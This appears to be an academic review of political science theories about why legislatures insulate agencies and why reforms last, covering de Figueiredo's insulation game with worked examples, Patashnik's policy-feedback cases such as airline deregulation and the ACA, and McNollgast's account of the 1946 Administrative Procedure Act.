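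Horn and Moe also differ on parliamentary systems. Moe and Caldwell expected governments there to make little use of formal insulation, because the next majority could simply remove it. Horn's framework applies to parliaments as well, and New Zealand adopted a merit civil service in 1912 that outlasted many changes of government. A new government evidently may not want to repeal such an arrangement even when it easily can, perhaps partly because it fears its own successors.

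### Can the account be wrong?

Almost any design keeps at least one of the four costs low. Detailed laws and removal protection lower commitment costs, while vague laws save Congress time and dismissal at will lowers agency costs. Nobody measures these costs in a common unit, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose weights that give it the lowest total cost. Even the list of costs varies, since Hawke gives constituent participation as the fourth where Johnson has uncertainty. Hawke admires the book but suspects that "with sufficient ingenuity an explanation can be provided for anything".

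The objection is weaker when researchers can observe the conditions before the legislature chooses, as Dan Wood and John Bohte later tried to do with turnover in Congress and conflict between the branches. The rule about stakes can be tested this way. It fits the United States fairly well. Social Security has millions of beneficiaries and a benefit formula written into law, while Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to license a much smaller group of broadcasters in the "public interest". The rule fits New Zealand's telephone companies less well. Hawke thought they should have been a clear case for self-regulation, because a few large firms could check on each other, and remarked that the theory seemed to imply that people should wait while the firms learned how. Parliament created a Telecommunications Commissioner in 2001.

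The clustering of state enterprises gives Horn's theory only limited support, because he built the theory to explain it. Economists can also explain much of the clustering by natural monopoly, since one railway or gas network can serve an area more cheaply than two. Horn notes that governments worldwide turned to privatisation after 1980. Countries still needed electricity and telephone services, so if costs determine the form of organisation, the theory has to explain which costs changed.

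Horn's theory predicts that a coalition will be most eager to protect its appointees when it expects to lose power. The timing of the merit system fits this prediction. Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced examinations for some federal jobs, in January 1883, two months after the Republicans lost their House majority and before the new members took their seats. But a disappointed office-seeker had shot President Garfield in 1881, and public anger gave legislators a reason to act whatever they expected at the next election.

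Johnson found that the framework "unravels a bit" in developing countries. On aid projects, the donor and the recipient government make the deal. Neither needs the votes of the farmers the project is supposed to help, so neither gains support by making the benefits last.

The original bargain can be hard to identify, even in a democracy with regular elections. New Zealanders in the 1980s spoke of an old compact in which voters had accepted higher taxes in return for full employment and welfare services. Hawke argues that people invented this compact in the 1960s and attributed it to the 1940s and 1950s. If so, no voter in the 1940s could have considered how long it would last before deciding whom to support.

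## De Figueiredo: which groups insulate and when opponents cooperate instead

Moe and Horn explain why a coalition might insulate an agency, but neither gives a rule for predicting which coalitions will. Rui de Figueiredo looked for one by modelling politics as a repeated game between two groups. If they played only once, the group in power would have every reason to destroy its opponents' programme, but because they play repeatedly, it also has to consider what those opponents will do once they return to office.

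### Two groups taking turns in office

De Figueiredo's working paper begins with a "reciprocity game" in which programmes cannot be insulated. Two interest groups, A and B, compete for power over an endless series of terms. Each term begins with an election, modelled as a random draw that A wins with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ. The winner puts its own programme into effect and, if the other group's programme is still running, chooses whether to overturn it.

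A group gets 1 for a term in which only its own programme runs, 0 when only its opponents' programme runs, and β, a number between 0 and 1, when both run. Next term counts δ times as much as this one, where δ is also between 0 and 1. Each group knows these numbers and sees everything the other does.

De Figueiredo asks when both groups will always leave each other's programmes alone, which he calls cooperation. He assumes each group uses the harshest credible threat, a grim trigger. A group leaves its opponents' programme alone until they overturn its own, then overturns theirs at every opportunity. If this threat cannot sustain cooperation, no milder one can. He also shows that punishments lasting only a few terms give similar results.

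His first proposition is that tolerance can last if β is high enough. Group A prefers it when β is greater than 1 − δ + δγ, and B when β is greater than 1 − δγ. Both conditions can hold only if β is above one half, so two programmes side by side must be worth more in total than one alone. That could happen because groups dislike risk, because stable policies work better, or because each group cares most about something different, as when legislators value spending in their own districts more than they mind paying for projects elsewhere.

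The second proposition is that tolerance becomes possible over a wider range of conditions as the two groups' chances of winning become more equal.

### A worked example

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. In each term that a group's programme runs, the group gains 10 and its opponents lose 4. If each side leaves the other's programme in place, each gets 6 a term. If each winner destroys the loser's programme, a group that wins with probability *a* expects 10*a* − 4(1 − *a*), or 14*a* − 4, a term.

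Destroying your opponents' programme today gains you 4, because you get 10 instead of 6. But it ends the truce, so in every later term you expect 14*a* − 4 instead of 6, a loss of 10 − 14*a*. All later terms together carry a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Tolerance therefore holds when

4 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](10 − 14*a*).

When each side has an even chance of winning, tolerance requires a δ of at least 0.57. If one group wins 60% of the time, its opponents would accept tolerance at a δ of 0.48, but the stronger group needs 0.71. Both must accept, so δ has to meet the stronger group's threshold. A group that wins more than about 71% of the time will never agree, because it averages more than 6 a term from open conflict.

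Bardhan and Yang (2004), in *Political Competition in Economic Perspective*, explain that a threat of retaliation deters a group more when its opponents are more likely to be able to carry it out. When competition is close, each group can retaliate about half the time.

Tolerance depends on the prospect of retaliation, which unpredictable elections weaken. If the two groups in the example took turns in office, tolerance would need a δ of only 0.4, because a group that broke the truce would face punishment in the next term. If a coin toss decided each election, that group might stay in power for several terms before being punished. De Figueiredo makes the same comparison in his general model.

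Tolerance also depends on how directly the two programmes conflict. If each programme harmed its opponents by 10, as much as it benefited its supporters, tolerance would leave both groups with nothing, and they could not sustain it however much they valued the future.

### Adding the option to insulate

De Figueiredo's second model, the "insulation game", adds the option for a group to insulate its programme the first time it holds power. An insulated programme survives whoever governs, but the group's payoff falls to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be.

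His third proposition is that both groups insulate when the cost of insulation is low, only one does when it is moderate, and neither does when it is high. His fourth is that as competition becomes closer, the range of costs at which only one group insulates narrows, and the ranges at which both or neither insulate widen.

To see this in the example, suppose an insulated programme is worth less than 10 a term but lasts for ever, δ is 0.9, and each winner destroys whatever it can. Your opponents' programme harms you equally whether or not you insulate your own, so you only need to compare the value of your own programme with and without insulation. Without insulation, it gives you 10 this term and an average of 10*a in later terms. When δ is 0.9, this term has a tenth of the total weight, so insulation is worthwhile if the insulated programme is worth at least 1 + 9*a per term.

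| Chances of winning | δ needed for tolerance | Least insulated value acceptable to the stronger group | Least insulated value acceptable to the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.57 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.71 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.95 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% and 20% | Impossible | 8.2 | 2.8 |

When the two groups have even odds of holding power, both insulate if insulation cuts the programme's value from 10 to 7, and neither does if it cuts the value to 4. When the odds are 80% and 20%, only the weaker group insulates in either case. The stronger group can leave its programme exposed because it will probably return to power soon and restore it, while the weaker group may wait many terms for another chance.

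Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, treats this as a commitment problem like those that can lead to coups and civil wars. The weaker group would avoid the drawbacks of insulation if it could trust the stronger one to spare its programme. But the stronger group cannot bind itself to do so, and its opponent holds office too rarely to punish a broken promise, so the weaker group insulates its programme.

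The case of evenly matched groups is less settled than de Figueiredo suggests. He writes that groups will never cooperate if insulation is worthwhile, but he works out when it is worthwhile by assuming opponents who destroy whatever they can. In the example, at even odds and with an insulated programme worth 7, a group that expects its opponent to tolerate its programme averages 6 a term by tolerating the opponent's in return. Insulating its own programme and destroying the opponent's would bring an average of at most 5.2, with later terms discounted. But a group that expects its opponent to destroy its programme does better by insulating it. Either pattern can therefore persist, depending on what the groups expect of each other. De Figueiredo acknowledges that his model can have more than one stable outcome.

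### The working paper and the published article

The reciprocity game resembles a parliamentary system, where a new majority can easily repeal a protective statute, while the insulation game resembles a system with many veto points, such as the American one. De Figueiredo organised his conclusions around this contrast in the version published in 2002. Groups in a system with few veto points are most likely to cooperate when their electoral odds are most even. In a system with many veto points, only electorally weak groups insulate their policies.

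Moe and Caldwell expected parliamentary governments to protect their policies by making repeal unpopular. De Figueiredo adds that two parties that regularly alternate in power may also leave each other's programmes in place out of self-interest. In his model, parties would show less of this restraint in a parliamentary country with one dominant party.

The versions differ mainly on close competition. The working paper's abstract includes the finding that a closer race makes it more likely that both groups insulate or that neither does. The published abstract omits this finding and presents insulation as something only weak groups do. It also concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare, so electoral competition is not a primary cause of inefficient government. The word "only" may be too strong, because in the table evenly matched groups that do not trust each other would both insulate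 if the drawbacks were small enough.

Scholars also describe the published model differently. Powell presents it with the working paper's fixed payoffs, whereas Strausz (2017), in *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, describes groups whose losses grow faster as a single policy moves further from their ideal. The working paper treats this second version as a special case of the fixed-payoff model and shows that equal odds favour compromise in that case too.

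When de Figueiredo changes the insulation game so that one group's gain is the other's loss, the fourth proposition no longer holds in general. A closer race can sometimes narrow the range of costs at which either both groups insulate or neither does. This matters for regulation, where a stricter rule can benefit one side and harm the other.

De Figueiredo also finds that tolerance is harder to sustain in systems with several veto points, though it is still easiest when the odds are even. Suppose a group must control three institutions to change a policy, and A has a 60% chance of winning each one, independently. If A's programme is in force, it survives the next election with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If B's is in force, it survives with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A therefore has less reason to fear retaliation than it would with a single institution. The veto points that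 protect a statute in Moe's account also delay the retaliation that sustains tolerance.

### How far this contradicts Moe

Part of the disagreement is about what "political uncertainty" means. If it means the chance that opponents will replace the current coalition, it is greatest for the weakest groups. De Figueiredo uses it to mean how unpredictable the next winner is, which is greatest when a group has a 50% chance of winning. He concedes in a footnote that his results support Moe's intuition if Moe means the first. According to *Strategic Delegation*, which reports an experiment with American state legislators, political scientists still disagree about how to define and measure electoral uncertainty.

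Strausz similarly argues that a government has the strongest motive to insulate agencies when it is certain to lose the next election, and so faces no uncertainty about the result.

Moe and de Figueiredo still differ over groups that usually win. Moe drew his account of insulation largely from consumer advocates and environmentalists, whom de Figueiredo describes as long shut out of power and unlikely to keep it once they had it. Such groups had good reason to accept serious drawbacks in exchange for protection. Moe did not ask whether business would do the same when it set up an agency. In de Figueiredo's model it usually would not, because a dominant group that insulated its programmes would accept those drawbacks term after term for protection it seldom needed.

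The model also implies that weak groups' programmes will work less well than those of strong groups, because only the weak groups' programmes have the extra procedures. De Figueiredo suggests that this poorer performance may seem to justify the weak groups' lack of power. Voters who see a clumsy consumer agency might blame its supporters rather than the threat that made them design it that way.

Moe thought political uncertainty helped make public agencies in general ineffective. De Figueiredo replies that groups will not insulate agencies when the drawbacks are too great, which limits the damage, and that the groups that usually win power create most agencies. The second point depends on groups creating agencies at a steady rate. If weak groups wait decades for power and then create several agencies at once, insulated agencies could make up a larger share of all agencies than those groups'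 share of time in office.

Independence can also come from agreement between opponents. Strausz models two parties that give different weight to the profits of a regulated monopoly. If each winner resets the regulator's aims, the firm's output changes with election results. He shows that the parties can do better by agreeing before the election on an agency with a fixed aim, and he argues that the 1970 overhaul of American postal regulation fits this account. His model assumes that the winner will honour the deal, which de Figueiredo's groups cannot count on. Still, his result means that an agency's independence does not by itself show that its founders were weak.

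### Radio regulation and the tariff

De Figueiredo illustrates the behaviour of strong groups with early American radio. The number of broadcasting stations grew from none at the start of 1919 to 564 by 1922, and their signals interfered with one another. Court rulings left the Secretary of Commerce unable to refuse licences. Broadcasters wanted regulation to end the interference and protect them from new competitors. Listeners and religious groups also wanted order, and consumers who might later have opposed the broadcasters were poorly organised.

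Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and replaced it with the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. Both had wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve the public interest. Congress also restricted appeals to the courts, even though some broadcasters who had lost their licences objected. De Figueiredo argues that the coalition did not expect hostile successors, so it could leave the agency this free.

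The case fits his model but is weak evidence for it over Moe's account, because Moe would also expect a group without serious opponents to give experts broad discretion. The strong coalition avoided a rigid mandate, but it partly insulated the commissions' membership from the next president. Both statutes gave commissioners fixed, staggered terms and limited how many could belong to one party.

The tariff is a more demanding case because Republicans generally favoured high tariffs to protect American industry, while Democrats wanted lower ones. In the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers eighteen times and Democrats five times. Republicans raised tariffs in 1890, 1897, 1922 and 1930, and Democrats cut them in 1894 and 1913. De Figueiredo also lists a Republican act of 1909 as a reduction. He attributes these swings to Republicans' much better odds of winning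 control, which gave them little reason to compromise.

In 1934 the Democrats changed their approach with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president negotiate tariff cuts with other countries. De Figueiredo follows scholars who argue that presidents tend to be less protectionist than members of Congress from the same party because presidents answer to a national electorate. Even a later Republican president might therefore keep tariffs lower than a Republican Congress would. In de Figueiredo's reading, the weaker party had insulated its policy, as his model predicts, while the dominant party had never done so.

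The history fits the model less well over shorter periods. Democrats won eight of the ten House elections from 1874 to 1892, and presidential elections in those years were often very close. Under the model, such conditions should make tolerance easier, yet in 1894 the Democrats cut the tariff that Republicans had raised four years earlier. De Figueiredo could answer that even odds help only when both sides gain enough from compromise, and perhaps on tariffs they did not, but in that case lopsided odds are not needed to explain the swings.

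The 1934 act is also an awkward example of insulation by a weak party. The Democrats had won the presidency and both chambers by wide margins in 1932, and they then controlled the House for all but four of the next sixty years. They could not have known that, and their long record of defeats may have led them to expect to lose power again. However, the act gave the president this authority for only three years at a time, so a hostile Congress could have ended it by not renewing it.

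De Figueiredo calls these "stylized examples", which makes it fairly clear that they are illustrations chosen to fit the model. Powell reports that de Figueiredo later found support for the model in the timing of state procedure acts and the item veto.

### Groups, odds and programmes that change

The model treats each group as a single player that gets its way whenever it wins. Real coalitions often need some of their opponents' votes, and the obstructive provisions that Moe described come from that bargaining. An agency created by a strong group might therefore have burdensome procedures because its opponents demanded them. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) make the related criticism that research on strategic delegation concentrates on politicians and officials and ignores what interest groups ask for.

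A truce is also harder to keep when neither side is a single player. Party leaders who prefer tolerance have to restrain members who campaigned on abolishing the other side's programme, and the leaders' successors may feel no obligation to continue the truce. The threat of permanent punishment is less believable because both sides might gain by forgiving a breach and starting again. De Figueiredo addresses this problem by working out shorter punishments in which the offender has a reason to take part.

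Each group must also be able to tell when the other has broken the truce. The repeal of a statute is obvious, but a new agency head who brings fewer cases may be hostile, cautious or short of staff. Supporters of the programme may mistake caution or a staff shortage for sabotage and retaliate, or they may let real sabotage go unpunished. Tolerance is therefore probably more fragile in practice than in a model where each group can see everything the other does.

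In the model, what groups do in office never changes their odds of winning. Bardhan and Yang discuss work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which rulers reject productive public investments because these would help challengers replace them. The same fear could make groups less willing to tolerate each other's programmes. A party might accept a labour law that costs its supporters money, but not one that also enlarges the unions that campaign against it. A programme can also change its own prospects by creating supporters who make it harder to attack. Patashnik's account begins with this effect.

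Finally, the model leaves out the risk that insulation fails early. In the example, a group with a 20% chance of winning each election accepts permanent insulation even if it cuts the programme's value from 10 to 2.8. If each term of hostile government instead has an even chance of breaking the insulation for good, the group accepts only if the insulated programme is worth at least 6.4. The weakest groups would gain the most from insulation that lasts, but they also spend the most time under governments that will try to break it.

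## Patashnik: reforms last when they change who has a stake in them

In *Reforms at Risk* (Princeton University Press, 2008), Eric Patashnik follows American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, air travel, pollution control, social insurance and government purchasing in the years after they passed. He concludes that a reform's survival depends largely on whether it breaks up the alliance of interests behind the old policy and gives people a stake in the new one.

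Political scientists call this policy feedback. Once in force, a policy changes the interests, investments and alliances that later support or attack it. Social Security is the standard example. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite Andrea Campbell's finding that the programme helped make older Americans the country's most politically active age group by giving them money and more confidence in their political influence.

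### The contest after enactment

Patashnik's cases are general-interest reforms, which give most people a small gain by taking privileges away from organised groups. If Congress abolishes a tax break worth $50 million a year to one company and shares the savings among 100 million taxpayers, each taxpayer gains 50 cents a year. The company has good reason to spend a few million dollars on getting the break back, while 50 cents is too little for any taxpayer to give up an afternoon to stop it.

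Such a reform can pass during an attention window, a short period in which an event or alarm makes politicians willing to act on a problem. The public then turns to other things, while the company's lobbyists keep working. They may not need a repeal, because new policies can destroy the reform's spirit while it stays on the books. Patashnik calls this "smothering," as Kelman explains in *How to sustain reforms*.

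In Patashnik's scheme, a reform's outcome depends on group investments and group identities. Investments are what firms and other groups spend on plans that pay off only if the reform continues. Identities are how groups understand their interests and whom they treat as allies. Combining the two gives four possible outcomes.

| | Modest investments | Extensive investments |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable identities and alliances** | Reversal | Entrenchment |
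| **Fluid identities and alliances** | Erosion | Reconfiguration |

Reversal is likely when the old alliance is intact and nobody would lose much by going back. Under erosion, the old alliance has loosened, but no one has invested enough in the reform to defend it, so it gradually weakens. Under entrenchment, the same groups still oppose each other, but they have invested too much in the reform to want it undone. Under reconfiguration, the old policy's defenders have disappeared or changed sides, and new groups depend on the reform.

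The quickest reversal in the book is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which expanded federal health insurance for older Americans. Congress passed it by a wide margin and repealed it about a year later. Beneficiaries had to pay for the expansion themselves, and the richest owed up to an extra $800 a year. Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, stresses that wealthy pensioners objected to paying for coverage they already had. Patashnik and Zelizer put more weight on the opponents' false claim that everyone would owe the full $800, which turned even poorer pensioners against a law that would have helped them. Both explanations can be true, and few people yet relied on the new benefits.

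### Airlines and taxes

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between which American cities and what they could charge. It protected the established airlines so well that it admitted no new major long-distance carrier in forty years. In the 1970s, according to the history that McDonnell summarises in *What caused airline deregulation*, congressional hearings attacked this protectionism and the reform-minded economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 then phased out the controls on routes and fares, and its sunset clause closed the board at the end of 1984.

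After the board closed, airlines seeking protection no longer had an agency to ask for it. New airlines started up, and companies spent heavily on new route networks. Some of the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt. Returning to the old rules would have hurt the surviving airlines, and many of the firms with the most reason to want those rules back no longer existed.

The Department of Transportation took over the board's remaining duties, including a programme of subsidised flights to small towns. Congress had originally guaranteed the flights for ten years and later made the programme permanent. It is an example of what Patashnik calls side payments, concessions that win votes for a reform or make it easier for the losers to accept.

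The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and made up the lost revenue by abolishing many tax breaks. It destroyed much of the business of selling tax shelters but left in place the political arrangements that produced tax breaks. Congress kept its old rules for passing tax bills, and the same lobbies could still give money to the members who wrote them. Even George H. W. Bush, vice-president when the Act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president. By 2005, Kamarck reports, Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed parts of the reform.

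Few people had invested in the reform in Patashnik's sense. A lower tax rate leaves families and firms with more money, but it seldom leads them to build anything that would lose value if the rate went up. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike wrote that the Act "did nothing to change tax politics," even though it profoundly changed tax policy.

The 1986 tax reform failed only in part. The top rate has never gone back to 50%, and the main rule against using paper losses to avoid tax still applies, but the principle that the tax code should have few exceptions has weakened.

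Airline deregulation may also have lasted partly because opponents could not easily undo it in small steps, whatever the airlines had invested. Lobbyists can win back tax breaks one at a time, as small clauses in large bills, but restoring the CAB would have required a single conspicuous law.

### Emissions trading and farm subsidies

In 1990 Congress set a national limit on power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and the government gave power companies most of the allowances for free. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell the allowances it no longer needed.

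This reform destroyed very little, and the same companies, state utility regulators and EPA officials continued to deal with each other. But the companies had spent money on scrubbers to remove sulphur from smoke or on switching to cleaner coal, and those that had saved up allowances would have lost out if the market had ended. The case fits entrenchment, and Patashnik wrote that the bargain survived "long after its enacting coalition left the political stage".

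The market did badly after the book came out. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against an EPA plan to tighten the limits through more trading, and the rules that eventually replaced it restricted trades between states. The price of an allowance fell from more than $1,000 at the end of 2005 to almost nothing by 2012. Owners had little legal protection because the 1990 law said that an allowance was not a property right. Yet emissions kept falling. Scrubbers are useful under almost any limit on sulphur, even without the market that gives allowances their value. The companies' investments therefore gave them more reason to live with clean-air rules than to defend trading.

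Before the 1996 farm law, known as "Freedom to Farm", subsidies rose when crop prices fell and depended on farmers planting particular crops. The law ended most planting controls and replaced the price-linked subsidies with fixed payments that would decline over seven years. Congress kept the Department of Agriculture, its own farm committees and even the old price-support statutes, which it suspended but did not repeal. The farm organisations remained as strong as before.

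Crop prices then dropped, Congress approved emergency payments, and by 2002 substantial subsidies were back. Farmers kept the freedom to choose their crops because they had changed what they grew and had little desire for the controls to return. Patashnik therefore treats the law as a mixed case. The reform did not cause the fall in prices, but it had given no organised group a reason to oppose the subsidies when farmers asked for them again.

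Both laws gave valuable side payments to the groups they affected, but such payments give recipients a reason to defend a reform only if they would lose them when the reform ended. This may explain much of the difference in how the two laws fared. Power companies would have lost the value of their allowances if trading ended, while farmers could take the fixed payments and still lobby for the old subsidies.

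### How much formal protection adds

Patashnik puts less weight on formal safeguards than the insurance theory does, and more on the supporters a policy gains after enactment. Patashnik and Zelizer object that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's "deck-stacking" account is static because it treats groups' preferences as fixed, although experience with a policy can change them. They add, much as Moe did, that losers often get some of the structures they prefer into the law too.

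The CAB had most of the formal protection a coalition could ask for. Its five members served staggered terms, the president could dismiss them only for stated causes, and no more than three could belong to one party. These rules did not stop a president from filling a vacancy with Kahn, or Congress from closing the board. Its stronger defence had been its clientele, meaning the organised groups that benefit from an agency and will defend it. That defence weakened when United, the largest airline, endorsed deregulation.

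Patashnik's theory is about why policies last, and in this case the policy lasted partly because an agency was abolished. The insurance theory usually assumes that protecting an agency protects what its founders wanted from it. But a coalition that wants to end a policy may do better to abolish the agency that runs it than to reform it, since a reformed agency could resume the old policy under new leaders.

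The Affordable Care Act (ACA), President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, allows a closer comparison because two of its parts had the same supporters and opponents in Congress. One part created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain Medicare costs. If spending grew too fast, the board would recommend savings, which the health secretary had to carry out unless Congress passed an alternative. The other part expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and had no comparable protection.

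Nobody ever served on the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018. The Medicaid expansion survived the 2017 attempt to repeal the ACA, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Patashnik told Grossmann, a political scientist who hosts a podcast, in an interview that Medicaid had helped save the whole law. Millions of people depended on the program, and governors, hospitals and insurers had acquired a stake in it too.

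This is good evidence that insulation cannot save an agency with powerful enemies and no clientele. It is weaker evidence that insulation is useless, because the board existed to take money away from doctors and hospitals, while Medicaid paid them. An insulated agency with a clientele might still outlast an uninsulated one.

Patashnik's advice is similar to what Moe and Caldwell expected parliamentary governments to do, which was to protect a policy by organising its recipients. He applies it to the United States, even though the many veto points there already make laws hard to repeal. His cases suggest that veto points do little to prevent slower damage, since a new tax break can pass all of them with hardly anyone objecting.

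### Weak and late feedback

By 2013 Patashnik was putting more emphasis on how often feedback fails. In an article, he and the historian Zelizer argue that many laws give nobody enough to defend. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s, for example, was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread the benefits across 227 congressional districts without increasing total funding. No place received enough to make the programme worth fighting for, and the government merged it into another fund a few years later.

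Late benefits cause similar trouble. The Social Security Act of 1935 began taxing wages in 1937 but would not have paid monthly pensions until 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and added benefits for surviving dependants. Medicare avoided the problem by starting within a year of its enactment. The ACA postponed most of its main benefits until 2014, and Patashnik and Zelizer thought the delay had held back growth in support for the law.

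The delay is dangerous because opponents may win an election in the meantime. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012 and found that a significant law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after passage and then drops sharply. Patashnik drew on their study in Washington Monthly in 2020 and concluded that feedback has to begin before opponents get their first chance to repeal the law.

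An industry may also spend heavily to comply with a reform without becoming loyal to it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis, and banks spent huge sums to comply. Patashnik and Zelizer found little sign that the law was changing how the industry did business. The banks seemed to want a diluted version, strict enough to reassure the public but with looser limits on their most profitable risks. Because they had already invested in compliance, they had a reason to avoid full repeal, which would have meant more uncertainty, but no reason to resist smaller cuts. Congress later relaxed some of the rules, with votes from both parties.

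Patashnik thinks such failures can be foreseen, and he wrote a checklist of warning signs with the political scientist Kent Weaver (Watson Institute 2020). He told Grossmann that one bad sign is a policy that spreads its benefits thinly but imposes large, early losses on particular groups. Much safety regulation fits this description, so the theory gives reason for pessimism about the kind of agency Moe studied.

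### Policies that organise their enemies

Feedback can also work against a policy. In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik studies backlash, in which people organise to resist a policy that threatens the existing order. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, he thinks a sustained backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. People must believe they will lose something substantial under the policy, and they need the resources to keep up a campaign and somewhere to fight it. American government offers many such places, since a group that loses in Congress can try the courts or a friendly state government.

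This complicates Moe and Caldwell's argument about veto points. The division of power that makes a law hard to repeal also gives its opponents more chances to obstruct it. Opponents of the ACA, for example, persuaded states to refuse the Medicaid expansion.

Patashnik collected episodes of backlash from *New York Times* articles published between 1960 and 2019. He found that they had become more frequent since the 1970s, that most were conservative, and that growing party polarisation explained part of the increase. The count depends on what one newspaper covered and how it described events, so the trend may partly reflect changes in journalism.

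SoRelle admires the book but doubts that all its cases count as backlash. Groups that bear concentrated costs usually fight back, and she sees little gain in calling it backlash when patients complain about their health insurance. She would reserve the term for reactions by people who believe they are losing status. That definition would make backlash easier to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, but it would exclude some of the campaigns that matter most to a regulator, since a company may attack an agency simply because it costs the company money.

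If strong policies can provoke strong opposition, reformers cannot always start with the strongest version. Patashnik's article *Limiting Policy Backlash* suggests, among other tactics, making a programme more redistributive only after it is established. In *Washington Monthly* he also advised splitting the opposition. A strict limit on methane leaks, for instance, might win over oil and gas companies that leak little, because it would hurt their competitors more.

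### Did he choose cases that fit?

Patashnik knew how each reform had turned out when he wrote *Reforms at Risk*. Patashnik and Zelizer quote Campbell's complaint that research on feedback has tended to select cases where feedback appeared. *Reforms at Risk* avoids the crudest form of this mistake by including failures, and *Countermobilization* also includes policies that met no backlash, such as the rescue of the savings and loan banks. But half a dozen reforms provide only a weak test of a scheme with four outcomes. There is also no agreed measure of investments or identities, so someone who already knows that a reform eroded can easily decide that investments in it were "modest".

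Judgements scholars made before the outcome was known are more useful. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer thought that consolidating the ACA would probably require a Democratic victory in the 2016 presidential election. The Democrats lost but most of the law survived, so the forecast was too pessimistic. Still, the parts that survived were largely those with organised support, which is consistent with the theory.

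Matthew Lockwood applied Patashnik's framework to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set legally binding emissions targets and created the Climate Change Committee to advise on them. In 2013 he found some support from business but only limited investment, and he called the Act's political future uncertain. In *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), he recalls that this seemed too pessimistic for many years, as other countries copied the Act. Agreement between the parties began to break down under Rishi Sunak, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Lockwood saw a weakness that others missed, although his forecast of an uncertain future would also have been consistent with continued agreement.

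### Does investment protect a policy, or follow from its safety?

Patashnik told Grossmann that durable policies encourage investments that are hard to reverse and "predicated on" the policy's continuation. If so, firms invest where they already expect a policy to last. Patashnik and Zelizer say that a narrow, bitter vote can discourage firms from adapting because it makes the government's promise less credible. A researcher could therefore find heavy investment in every lasting reform even if the investment did nothing to protect those reforms. A study of referendums also finds that policies can persist even when public support doesn't grow.

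Suppose a firm can spend $100 million on equipment that earns $20 million at the end of each year in which a policy is still in force, and nothing after repeal. If the yearly risk of repeal is 10%, the firm expects to earn $180 million in total, ignoring interest, so it invests. If the risk is 25%, it expects only $60 million, so it doesn't invest. In this example, the firm responds to the risk of repeal but doesn't change it.

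Now suppose investment does help, so that the yearly risk is 10% if most firms invest and 25% if few do. Each firm will invest if it expects the others to and hold back if it doesn't, so whichever expectation the firms share will prove correct. Two equally good reforms could therefore fare very differently because of what people expected in the first year or two.

Airline deregulation is fairly good evidence that firms' investments help a reform last. Once new competitors could take their passengers, established airlines had to change their routes and costs immediately, whether or not they expected deregulation to last. Reforms that let firms wait are much weaker evidence.

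Formal protection also matters more in this example than in Patashnik's account. If a statute that is hard to repeal cuts the risk from 25% to 15% while few firms have invested, a firm that invests $100 million can expect about $113 million back even if the others don't invest. Each firm then has a reason to invest, and once most do, the risk falls to 10%. Insulation that would fail against a determined opponent after ten years could still be worth having if it made supporters confident enough to commit in the first two years.

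## Evidence on who insulates agencies and when

If insulation works as insurance, coalitions should choose it more often when they expect to lose power. This is hard to test because nobody records what legislators privately expected. Researchers infer these expectations from seat counts, past elections or turnover in Congress, and then have to consider what else was changing at the same time.

### The 1946 Administrative Procedure Act

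The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 set standard procedures for nearly all federal agencies. Supporters of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and economic regulation, had fought such procedures for a decade. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing as McNollgast (1999), asked why New Deal supporters then accepted them.

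In the mid-1930s, New Deal Democrats held the presidency and Congress, and loose procedures let friendly officials act quickly. Judges were the New Deal Democrats' main opponents. They issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws in about two years, and stricter procedures would have given them more grounds to intervene. In 1940, Republicans and southern Democrats passed the Walter–Logan bill, which would have greatly widened judicial review of agencies, but Roosevelt vetoed it.

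By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and his successor, Harry Truman, looked likely to lose in 1948. A Republican president could then use the loose procedures to undo the New Deal through his appointees. The courts had also become friendlier to it, since Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices.

An example with invented numbers shows what the Democrats stood to gain from the APA. Suppose policy stands at 20 on a scale where 100 means no regulation, and loose procedures let an agency move it by up to 30 points. A Republican president can then move policy to 50 and veto any bill that would move it back. If the APA limits the agency to 10 points, he can move policy only to 30.

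Congress passed the APA without a recorded vote, so McNollgast tested the argument on the 1940 votes on the Walter–Logan bill. When the House tried to override Roosevelt's veto, northern Democrats voted 93 to 12 against the override and Republicans voted 114 to 2 in favour. After allowing for party and region, McNollgast found that members with more conservative voting records on economic policy were much more likely to support the bill. The coefficient for the whole House was 7.8, about seven times its standard error. Members' voting records on civil rights made no clear difference.

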